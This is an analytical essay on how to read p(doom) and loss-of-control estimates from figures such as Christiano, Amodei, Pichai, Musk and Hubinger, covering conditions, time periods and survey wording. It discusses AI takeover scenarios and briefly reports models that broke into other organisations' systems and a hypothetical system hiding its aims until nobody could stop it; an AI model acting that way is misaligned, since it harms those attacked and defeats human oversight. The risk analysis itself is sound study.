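Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, has published the kind of breakdown that Amodei has not. He is not a lab leader, though he helps oversee OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026 and announced that he would also sit on its Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer.

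In a 2023 post, Christiano wrote that people often asked him for the probability of "a really bad outcome from AI", a phrase very close to Amodei's. He replied that the question had many versions with different answers. One reason is that humanity could have a bad future without dying, for instance if AI systems take over but leave people alive. Another is that people could die soon after powerful AI arrives without being killed by AI. For example, AI might speed up technological change so much that some other new danger, such as a more destructive war, kills them.

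He then gave these estimates, in which "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, of which: | 22% |
| – by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| – later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, of which: | 20% |
| – because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
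| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without a takeover, and a further 15% for other permanent mistakes. Christiano's examples of such mistakes included people driving themselves crazy, creating a lasting dystopia and making unwise commitments.

An interviewer who asked him for his p(doom) that year could have heard 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on how they defined "doom", even though his underlying beliefs were the same in each case.

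Strictly speaking, none of the figures is an estimate of extinction. Christiano said in a reply that "most humans" meant more than half. When he added up the 46%, he labelled the 9% for mass death without a takeover as extinction, which he later admitted was imprecise. A war that killed five billion people would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but three billion survivors might rebuild.

Christiano may have expected more than half of all takeovers to kill most people. Dividing his 11% by his 22% gives half, but one reader pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no such limit. In the other takeovers, AI systems would govern the world and most people would live. Christiano wrote that such a future might not be "objectively terrible", though humanity would have given up control over its destiny.

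Christiano's numbers also show how much smaller one part of a broad estimate like Amodei's might be than the total. Christiano gave a 20% probability to most people dying, less than half the 46% he gave to an irreversibly damaged future. Applying the same ratio to Amodei's 25% would put the probability of most people dying at about 11%. This is only an illustration, because there is no evidence that Amodei shares Christiano's ratio, and their totals don't cover quite the same futures. For example, Amodei's might include a pandemic followed by a full recovery, which Christiano's would exclude because the damage isn't irreversible.

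Separating the outcomes makes clear what Christiano was guessing at, but it does not make the numbers more accurate. He described them as best guesses and told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50% one day and 66% or 33% on another. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his daily work, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that.

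A commenter who tried the same exercise gave 31% to doom, 36% to a fine outcome and 33% to futures that fit none of his categories. He put the chance that everyone dies at about 15–20%, because he thought many people would live reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers he imagined. Amodei's split of 25% and 75% leaves no share for unclassified futures.

### What "loss of control" adds

In September 2026, Christiano wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

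"Loss of control" can describe events of very different sizes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades them on severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. If an AI agent ignores its instructions and deletes a company's files, and engineers shut it down within the hour, the loss of control is minor and temporary. Christiano's wording excludes cases like that. "Catastrophic" implies high severity and "irreversible" implies that nobody can interrupt the harm, so he was describing permanent disempowerment or something worse.

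He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He apparently gave these numbers in a note to the sentence about loss of control, in which case they are estimates of that outcome and not of how many people would die. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "if that happens then most people could die". He was more tentative about the deaths, saying only that they could follow, and he did not estimate how likely they are.

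News coverage blurred this distinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano as backing a warning of potential human extinction. His percentages apparently concerned control. He had also written about the possible death of most people, which makes the presentation understandable, but that outcome falls short of extinction.

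Christiano's September figure for one year was 4%. In November he gave an audience a figure of "maybe" 20%, also for one year. He may have become more worried in between, or the difference may partly reflect the day-to-day variation he had warned about in 2023. But he had also changed the outcome to include AI badly disrupting people's lives, which could happen without any irreversible loss of control, for instance if a cyberattack shut down the power grid for a month. A list of the percentages alone would make his fear appear to have grown fivefold in two months.

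## Do the figures already count on safety efforts?

Christiano's yearly figure rose partly because he changed which outcome he was estimating. A figure can also change while the outcome stays the same, because the danger depends on what people do about it. Anyone who gives a single percentage has to make an assumption about what people will do.

Lab leaders rarely say what safety efforts their figures assume. A figure of 25% may be the chance of catastrophe after all the safety work, regulation and restraint the speaker expects. It may also be the chance if nobody does more than they are doing now, which is how people often phrase a warning, or the chance if the speaker's own lab does its part, whatever its rivals do.

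The formula for an unconditional estimate shows how large the gap between these can be. Here D is a catastrophe, and the condition, S, is that safety efforts succeed:

**P(D) = P(D given S) × P(S) + P(D given not S) × P(not S)**

Suppose a lab leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if safety efforts succeed and 50% if they fail, and gives them a 60% chance of success. The overall risk is then 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.06 + 0.20, or 26%. The leader could answer 10%, 26% or 50%, depending on whether an interviewer asks about the risk if safety efforts succeed, the overall risk, or the risk if they fail.

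The 60% is mostly a judgement about companies and governments. A colleague who agreed with the 10% and the 50% but gave the efforts a 90% chance of success would arrive at 14%. Another who gave them a 30% chance would arrive at 38%, even though the two agree about the technology.

Two people can also agree on a 25% total risk and a 60% chance that safety efforts succeed, yet disagree about how much those efforts matter. One might think almost everything depends on them and put the risk at 5% if they succeed and 55% if they fail. The other might think they hardly matter and put the risk at 23% if they succeed and 28% if they fail.

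The risk with no further effort may be lower than the risk if efforts fail, because the problem might turn out to be easy. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* summarises the views of Gleave, an AI safety researcher, who gave a 20–30% chance that safety will almost certainly be solved by default. He gave about 10% to its being very hard in the way that Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would argue, and the remaining 60–70% to current work having some impact. If the lab leader in the example saw a 25% chance that safety would be solved without further effort, the risk with no further effort would be 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.75, or 40%, instead of 50%.

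Even "no further effort" is vague. It could mean that all safety work stops tomorrow, or that it continues at today's level while AI becomes more powerful. Gleave presumably meant something like the second, with developers fixing problems as they run into them.

### The difference one lab makes

None of these percentages shows how much a particular company adds to the risk or takes away from it. That requires a comparison:

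**Effect of the lab = P(D given that it does its part) − P(D given that it does not)**

If the leader's own lab raises the chance of success in the example from 55% to 60%, it lowers the risk from 28% to 26%. A leader who is certain that the lab will do its part would give 26% both as an overall estimate and as an estimate that assumes the lab's contribution. A listener who accepts the same figures but is less sure that the lab will do its part would put the overall risk above 26%.

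No lab leader appears to have published an estimate of this difference, although arguments about whether a lab should exist depend on it. Amodei's 25% chance of disaster, which critics sometimes cite when they ask how he can build the technology, is his estimate for the world as a whole, and much of that risk might remain if Anthropic closed. Amodei (2026) defends the company on roughly these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic has tried to make companies compete on safety. He also concedes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. His 25% is compatible with Anthropic lowering the risk, by mainly improving its rivals' behaviour, or raising it, by mainly making them hurry.

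### Pichai's two quantities

Sundar Pichai gave no number, but he came closer than most lab leaders to separating the danger from efforts to reduce it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman described p(doom) as the probability that AGI and then superintelligence might destroy all of human civilisation, put his own at about 10%, and asked for Pichai's.

Pichai argued that if p(doom) were high, everyone would at some point unite to bring it down, which gave the risk a "self-modulating aspect". He was therefore optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, even though he thought "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He drew on his experience of running a large organisation, which he thought could achieve almost anything once its people shared a goal, but he admitted that organising all of humanity that way is very hard.

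The "underlying risk" is presumably the chance of catastrophe if people do not rally. His optimism concerns the overall chance, which accounts for how likely they are to do so. He can therefore be optimistic even if the underlying risk is high. If, hypothetically, the risk is 40% without a rally and 5% with one, and a rally is 80% likely, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 12%.

A trailer at the start of the same transcript quotes him as saying nearly the opposite, that his optimism "doesn't mean" he thinks the underlying risk is high. The version in the main conversation is more believable because it fits his next remark, that he still has faith in humanity to rise to the moment, and because PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (2025) quotes him the same way.

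Windows Central's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* calls that probability "pretty high" in its headline and adds that Pichai is counting on humanity to rally. The headline mistakenly uses "probability" for the underlying risk, which doesn't account for the rally. If Pichai expects the rally to work, his probability of doom is lower than that risk, and he may not consider it high.

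Pichai's optimism requires people to notice the danger in time, agree about it and be able to act. Events in 2026 offer some support, because they roughly followed the sequence he predicted. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that by September the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. Calls for restraint are only the beginning of a response, though, and a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would give people much less reason to unite.

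The response might also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Someone who thinks politics is that slow could accept everything Pichai says about human motives and still give a much higher overall probability.

Fridman then suggested comparing p(doom) with AI to p(doom) without it. He said AI might help prevent wars and other disasters that would otherwise destroy civilisation, and Pichai agreed. That comparison is relevant to whether to build AI at all, but it requires an estimate of the danger from every other cause, which a p(doom) for AI does not include.

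### Legg's answer about "badly done AI"

Shane Legg gave his range of 5–50% in answer to a conditional question. In 2011, interviewer Alexander Kruel asked him for the probability of negative or extremely negative consequences "as a result of badly done AI". According to an explanatory note, this meant P(negative consequences given badly done AI), with "negative" defined as human extinction.

Legg replied that much depended on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a year of something like human-level AI from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote that he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

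If Legg was answering the question as worded, his range assumes that somebody has built AI badly, so his overall estimate should be lower. If he thought there was an even chance of that and no danger from well-built AI, the range would fall to 2.5–25%. But Legg never repeated the words "badly done". He replaced the question's vague outcome with a more precise one, and he may have dropped its condition too. Nobody can tell from the text whether he did, and readers who see "5–50%" in a table without the question won't know that the figure is ambiguous.

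The 5–50% figure also may not be a range in the usual sense, since "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" sounds like two examples of numbers he would not rule out.

*Interview Series On Risks From AI* includes a version of Kruel's question with a different condition. It concerns the probability of human extinction within 100 years, given that somebody creates AI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". This assumes much less than that the AI was badly made, since a careful team could build a system that behaved well for decades and still be unable to prove beforehand that it was harmless. Someone could reasonably give a much lower figure here than for badly done AI, even though the period is longer.

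Another of Legg's answers depends on an assumption about safety work. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The question came with a note to assume that nobody did anything to mitigate the risks. His ranking may therefore show which danger he thought would be worst if everyone ignored it, which may not be the one he considered most likely.

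### Whether Amodei's 25% includes the response he urges

Indirect evidence suggests that Amodei's 25% already accounts for safety efforts. But he usually combines his warnings with calls to act, so the figure could instead be his estimate of the risk if people ignore him.

In March 2023, four months before Amodei gave his "maybe 10% or 20%" in Utah, Anthropic described three kinds of scenario in *Core Views on AI Safety*. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely enough to make advanced AI safe. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the right course is not to build it.

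Anthropic attached no probabilities to these scenarios. If Amodei thinks in the same way, an overall estimate from him would average across all three. Safety research would make a decisive difference mainly in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones only restraint succeeds, so his figure would depend partly on whether he expected companies and governments to stop in time.

Amodei made his clearest statement about the effect of action in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that "if we act decisively and carefully, the risks can be overcome" and that he would even call the odds good. Axios accordingly presented the essay as a warning about what would happen without quick and intelligent intervention.

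Four months earlier he had given a 75% chance that things would go really, really well. If he had meant 75% even if nobody did anything more, he would have had little reason in January to make good odds depend on decisive action. So the 25% is probably not his estimate for a world that makes no further effort.

The 25% could still assume that safety efforts succeed, in which case his overall figure would be higher. That seems less likely, because he stated no such assumption when he gave the number. In June 2026 he also treated 25% as too high, which suggests he thought people could still reduce it. The most natural interpretation is that 25% was his probability after the efforts he expected in September 2025, including Anthropic's own. If so, his probability would be lower given decisive action and higher given no further effort.

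We can infer less from Musk's percentages. His reported remarks contain no "if", which again suggests an overall estimate, but they don't show how much safety work he expected.

Amodei's later warnings are conditional. On 12 September 2026 he called for slower development and warned that rogue AI agents acting in swarms could seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. ABC7 reports this as what could happen "unless" companies devoted more time to safeguards, and Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, as what could happen "otherwise". Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report in which he warns of what could follow if people left the development "unchecked". All three accounts describe a future without the response he was asking for, so comparing them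 with the 25% means comparing a conditional warning with what is probably an unconditional estimate.

In the September essay, Amodei also wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. In January he had still argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. His 25% from 2025 therefore can't have relied much on a worldwide slowdown.

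It is unclear whether that figure should have gone up or down since then. Amodei was alarmed because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, which makes a failure of safety efforts more dangerous or more likely. But others in the industry had begun to favour restraint. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying he expects and hopes for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the labs have established shared safety standards. Altman wrote that development should be slower than it otherwise could be.

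Such changes can cancel out. In the example at the start, if the risk after failure rises from 50% to 62% while the chance of success rises from 60% to 70%, the overall figure is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.62 × 0.30, which is still about 26%. A lab leader who repeated an old percentage in late 2026 might therefore have revised nearly all the estimates behind it.

Pachocki's remark is also useful because he forecasts the response itself, which people in the industry seldom do, although he mixed the forecast with a hope and gave no probability. Working out a lab leader's overall estimate requires knowing how likely the leader thinks a slowdown is, and the catastrophe percentage alone does not show this.

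By November, Amodei was objecting to how people talk about such percentages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what the models are doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. This is consistent with giving a figure of 25%. A doctor can put a patient's chance of a heart attack at 25% while believing that diet and medicine would change it, provided the 25% allows for how likely the patient is to follow the advice.

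### How Toby Ord stated his assumptions

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord said that his estimates, including the one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes, already allowed for the response he expected from humanity. The lab leaders have not told readers this about their own figures. Ord contrasted his estimates with ones that assume "business as usual", meaning that concern about the risks and spending on them stay at today's level. He wrote that this assumption would have made his numbers substantially higher and misled readers about what was likely to happen.

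He illustrated the size of the gap with Russian roulette. Humanity was perhaps heading for a game with two bullets in a six-chamber gun, a risk of one in three, but he expected it to remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, which would halve the risk to one in six. He added that people could reduce the risk further by doing better than he expected.

Ord's comparison is rough and covers all existential risks together. His one in ten for unaligned AI also accounts for the response he expects, but he gave no separate business-as-usual figure for AI. Doubling the one in ten to get one would mean assuming that people respond equally well to every danger. Still, a reader of his book knows what he assumed for the main number and roughly how much it would change without that assumption. Amodei could have given the same information about his 25% in a sentence or two.

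### Forecasts that change what people do

One objection to asking for a number that includes humanity's response is that the number may affect the response. If a lab leader announces a 40% chance of catastrophe, frightened governments may impose limits that reduce it to 20%, making the original estimate wrong. If the leader announces 20%, people may relax and the risk may go up.

The reply is that a forecaster can take the expected reaction into account, including the reaction to the forecast. Let p be the announced probability and r(p) the probability of catastrophe once people have heard it. The forecaster needs a number that remains correct after publication:

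**p = r(p)**

Suppose the risk would be 40% if nobody were worried, and every 10 points in the announced figure cause enough action to reduce it by 5 points. If p is the announced figure, the resulting risk is r(p) = 0.40 − 0.5p. Announcing 40% reduces the risk to 20%, while announcing 20% reduces it to 30%. Announcing about 27% reduces it to about 27%, so that figure still matches the risk after people react to it. The economist Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in 1954, when people worried that publishing them would change how voters behaved.

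If the public's reaction varies smoothly with the announced figure, there is always some figure that remains correct after it is announced. If the reaction is abrupt, there may not be one. For example, governments might ignore any figure below 30%, which leaves the risk at 40%, and act forcefully on any figure of 30% or more, which cuts the risk to 10%. Any announced figure below 30% would then be too low, and any other would be too high. The forecaster could still hold a correct estimate privately but could not publish one.

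A single percentage from one chief executive probably changes the risk very little, so the correction is small. Warnings as a whole may have more influence. Amodei published his call for a slowdown days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate had drawn enormous attention. The timing doesn't show that they caused his call, and Amodei attributed his change of mind to developments over several months.

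Alarm does not always reduce the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who think nothing can help will not try. Legg said in 2011 that awareness of the risk was too low, but that greater awareness could also do harm, because companies or governments that secretly panicked might start an arms race. Pichai assumes that people who see a high risk will work together. If they race each other instead, r(p) rises with p, so a higher forecast makes catastrophe more likely.

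A forecaster can avoid this difficulty by giving a conditional estimate, such as a 50% chance of catastrophe if nobody does anything more. If the warning then prompts people to act, that doesn't make the estimate wrong, because it only covered the case where they don't. But nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without that action, so the estimate will remain untested.

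## Over what period are the figures meant to apply?

Nobody can check an estimate until its deadline has passed, and most lab leaders' figures have no deadline. Amodei has given a probability of catastrophe at least three times since 2023, apparently never with a date. Ben Mann's estimate of 0–10% and Yann LeCun's of below 0.01% don't seem to have come with one either. In September 2026, Amodei gave a period of six to twelve months for his warning about swarms of rogue agents, but no percentage.

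Anyone who wants to know what 25% means therefore has to supply the period, and there are several candidates:

- By a calendar year, such as 2035. Survey organisers usually fix a date like this before they ask the question.
- Within some number of years after AGI arrives. Shane Legg's 5–50% has this form, since he was discussing extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI.
- This century, which is close to the hundred years that Toby Ord used.
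- Ever, which is apparently how Lex Fridman uses the term p(doom).

The probability of catastrophe is higher for later deadlines, but a figure for the years after AGI arrives can't be ranked this way against figures with calendar deadlines. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe within ten years of AGI at 40%, but the chance that AGI arrives before 2035 at only 10%. Their estimate for an AGI catastrophe by 2035 would then be at most 4%.

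### Musk's answer to Ted Cruz

Musk is the only lab leader known to have given both a percentage and a number of years from the present. In March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas interviewed him at the White House for the podcast *Verdict* and asked how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk put it at 20%, or maybe 10%. Cruz then asked about the time frame.

Published versions of the reply differ. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* has "in five to ten years". The transcript from The Singju Post (2025) has "Actually 10 years", while the one in Metacast's *Complete Interview* (2025) has "Fat ten years so soon?", which runs Musk's answer together with Cruz's surprised response. "Actually ten" and "fat ten" both look like mishearings of "five to ten", so The Spectator's version is probably right. Both transcripts also omit the 20% and give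 only "maybe 10%". Musk next compared the situation to a glass that was "80 to 90% full", which supports the version that includes the 20%.

Even the correct wording is ambiguous. Musk may have meant that killer robots could annihilate humanity at any time up to 2035, so his 10–20% would cover only the years until then. Or he may have meant that the danger would begin in five to ten years, once there were enough robots, in which case the figure has no end date. The context slightly favours the second meaning, because Musk was already picturing the mid-2030s. Cruz had just asked what life would be like in ten years, and Musk had described billions of humanoid robots and AI smarter than the smartest human.

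The Houston Chronicle used the first meaning in a report that Tribune News Service distributed as *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, which put the odds at 10–20% "within the next 10 years". Cruz's reaction, "So soon?", also fits that meaning. It is the more natural reading of an answer to a question about a time frame, but the word "within" came from the newspaper.

In July 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of the Cruz interview during The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked whether he still saw a 10–20% chance of killer robots ending humanity, he said that in the long run we are all dead and talked about the heat death of the universe. She pointed out that ten years was much sooner than that. He didn't dispute the ten years, but he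 didn't confirm the percentage or give a new one.

The columnist Francis Fong's account of this interview attributed the 10–20% to Musk, but the transcript shows that Minton Beddoes brought up the figure, quoting what Musk had told Cruz.

By then, sixteen months of Musk's ten years had passed. Counted from the original conversation, the period ends in March 2035, but anyone who hears "ten years" in a later interview will probably count from the date of that interview. Retelling the story can have the same effect. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’ and Said Elon Musk Told Him* reports that Cruz recalled the exchange on the television programme in September 2026. Viewers who took "five to ten years" as current would have put the end of the period in 2036.

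### What the leaders' AGI dates suggest

Lab leaders are much more willing to put a date on AGI than on catastrophe. If a leader thinks the main danger comes from AGI and expects AGI around 2030, their percentage may well apply to the 2030s.

| Lab leader | Date of statement | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", better than a Nobel laureate in most fields | Possibly within one to two years, possibly much later |
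| Demis Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI | About 2030, give or take a year |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher, as a goal for OpenAI | March 2028 |
| Elon Musk | July 2026 | AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 |

Amodei's estimate is from *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Altman announced his goal on an OpenAI livestream. Hassabis gave his date in a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published with an automatically generated transcript. The transcript prints the date as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", but Hassabis must have meant the year 2030, because he had just said that AGI was only a few years away.

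These dates don't reliably show what period anyone's catastrophe figure covers, partly because they refer to different things. Altman's goal concerns one kind of work, while Musk's milestone is far beyond AGI. Some of the dates are also less definite than they look. Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, which leaves a 50% chance that it arrives later or not at all. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of this estimate in a debate with Amodei, transcribed by Versolexis, Hassabis replied that he was still on the same kind of timeline.

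A more serious difficulty is that the danger may not peak when AGI arrives. Someone may expect AGI within two years and still place most of the risk in the decades after it, for instance because they think people will hand over power to machines gradually. Musk gave a practical reason for a delay when he told The Economist that AI was still largely confined to the digital realm and needed robots to act on the physical world. If he is right, AI could not use robots to kill people until factories had built them, however capable the software was. Hassabis expects the transformation to take about a decade, and he has described what humanity might achieve over the next 10, 20 or 30 years if it gets the technology right.

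Some of the danger could also come before AGI. Amodei's range reportedly includes misuse and conflict. A terrorist group could use AI to help make a biological weapon even if no system could match humans at everything else.

A probability with a deadline also depends on which event has to happen by then. Hassabis said at Stanford that the next few years would be critical in determining which way the future goes. Suppose developers irreversibly lose control of AI in 2030 and the last humans die in 2060. A forecaster who counts permanent disempowerment would date the catastrophe to 2030, while one who counts only extinction would date it to 2060. Even if both expected this same course of events, they could give very different probabilities of catastrophe by 2040.

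Musk's predictions contain a gap of this kind. When Minton Beddoes asked if he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he said they were unlikely to be in control. The video description for The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) is more definite and says he thinks humans "will no longer be in control". He apparently gives more than 50% to a loss of control by 2036, while his figure for annihilation over much the same period was 10–20%. He doesn't treat losing control as a disaster because he thinks AI will probably want people to be happy and prosper. Anyone who counts permanent disempowerment as doom could fairly put Musk's p(doom) for 2036 above 50%.

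He has also come to expect faster AI progress since he spoke to Cruz. In March 2025 he expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human in ten years. By July 2026 he thought it might exceed all humans put together in about five. If his time frame for killer robots depended on that progress, it should have shortened too, but he has not publicly revised it.

### Converting a figure from one period to another

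If the risk were the same every year, converting between periods would be simple. Let h be the chance of catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened yet. The chance of catastrophe within T years is then:

**P(T) = 1 − (1 − h)^T**

If the 25% covers the next ten years and the yearly risk h is constant, then (1 − h)^10 = 0.75, so h is about 2.8%. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is about 88%. If the 25% covers all 74 years instead, the yearly risk is about 0.4%, and the chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is about 4%.

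| Period that the 25% covers | Yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.8% | 25% | 88% |
| 25 years | 1.1% | 11% | 57% |
| 74 years | 0.4% | 4% | 25% |

Two people who both answer 25% could therefore disagree about the coming decade by a factor of more than six.

A fixed deadline also means that the number should change as time passes. Suppose someone in 2023 estimated a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2033, with the risk spread evenly over the ten years. After three years without a catastrophe, the chance for the remaining seven is 1 − 0.75^0.7, or about 18%. In 2023 Amodei gave a range with 25% at the top, in 2025 he gave 25%, and in 2026 he discussed the same figure. He may have no deadline in mind, or one that moves forward each year, or bad news about AI may have offset the effect of the years that passed safely.

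However, a constant yearly risk is a poor model of how most people in the field think about AI. It suits dangers such as asteroid strikes, where the risk is about the same from one century to the next. If the period is "ever", any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually brings the total to almost 100%, so someone who gives 25% must believe that the yearly risk will fall towards zero. They might think, for example, that once people have built superintelligence safely, it will help keep the danger low from then on.

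Many people expect most of the danger to come at one transition, when AI first becomes more capable than humanity. If catastrophe would follow soon after a transition that goes wrong, the calculation is:

**P(catastrophe by T) = P(transition by T) × P(catastrophe given the transition)**

Suppose someone thinks the transition has a 90% chance of happening within ten years and is certain to happen by 2100. If they give a 25% chance of catastrophe within ten years, the chance that the transition ends in catastrophe must be 0.25 / 0.90, or about 28%. That is also the chance of catastrophe by 2100, whereas the constant-risk model gave 88%. If the 25% is instead for 2100, the chance within ten years is 0.90 × 0.25, or 22.5%, compared with 4% under constant risk.

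For someone with these beliefs, it hardly matters whether 25% refers to a decade or a century, but the period makes a great deal of difference if the transition may be far away. If the transition has only a 20% chance of happening within ten years, a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 becomes 5% for the first decade.

Amodei's forecasts of powerful AI are closer to those of the person who expects an early transition, so the missing period may distort his 25% less than the constant-risk table suggests. But neither model fits all the dangers he reportedly includes. An AI takeover might have one decisive moment, while terrorists could try to make a biological weapon in any year when capable AI is available to them. Converting his combined figure to a specific period would require converting the probability of each danger separately, and he hasn't published those probabilities.

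### Coxon's decade and Hubinger's decade

In September 2026, people publicly confused two deadlines that sounded alike. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts on X. He wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives phrase their fears more mildly in the press.

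Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate was more than 10% "within the next decade".

Coxon's decade ends with the 2020s, or at the latest with 2030. Hubinger's decade most naturally means the ten years up to September 2036. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* points out that Hubinger's forecast covers a longer period than Coxon's warning, and Fortune (2026) also distinguished between the two.

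Others combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, does this and credits the result to Coxon, although neither man made that forecast. The body of the article attributes the percentage to Hubinger and gives the right period. Shendruk also restated Hubinger's figure as applying "by 2030".

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* makes a vaguer version of the same mistake. It describes three Anthropic researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had named that deadline. The third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years" and gave no percentage.

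The confusion is understandable because Hubinger began by agreeing with a post that contained the earlier deadline. His "more than 10%" covered ten years, about three times as long as what remains of the 2020s, though he may well also think that AI could kill everyone by 2030. If the risk is 10% spread evenly over ten years from September 2026, the chance by the end of 2029 is only about 3%. If it were 10% by the end of 2029, the same yearly risk would add up to about 27% over the full ten years.

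Those conversions only illustrate the scale of the error, because Hubinger doesn't seem to think the risk is constant. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and worried that AI might soon improve itself to the point where it threatened humanity. That would put little of his 10% in the immediate future. How much of it falls before 2030 depends on when he expects self-improvement to reach that point, and he didn't give a date.

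Hubinger's post was still much more precise than the lab leaders' usual answers. He specified the outcome as AI killing all humans within ten years. The AI newsletter Interconnects gave him credit for being clear about the outcome, though its author considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. When Axios set Hubinger's estimate beside those of Amodei, Musk and Geoffrey Hinton, it printed no period for the other three, even though Musk had once given one.

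His figure of "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, but he did not say whether his estimate allowed for the chance that somebody finds one in time.

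## Can the figures be compared with surveys of researchers and forecasters?

Surveys avoid much of this vagueness by asking many people the same written question. News reports often print the results beside lab leaders' percentages. In September 2026, Scribner gave Musk's 20% and Amodei's 10–25% in the same article as a chart of expert opinion, where the highest figure was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities. The experts were estimating the chance of a much smaller disaster, occurring by 2030 with no new safeguards, so the similar numbers don't show that they agree with the lab leaders.

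Few comparisons between the leaders' figures and the surveys are valid. Musk's figure for the annihilation of humanity is higher than the median researcher's under nearly any interpretation. Amodei's 25% covers too many outcomes to rank against most survey results.

### Three wordings of one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Each respondent received at most one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random.

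The first version of the question concerned the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second was limited to a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first, with "within the next 100 years" added. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also give the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more.

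| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control future advanced AI, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

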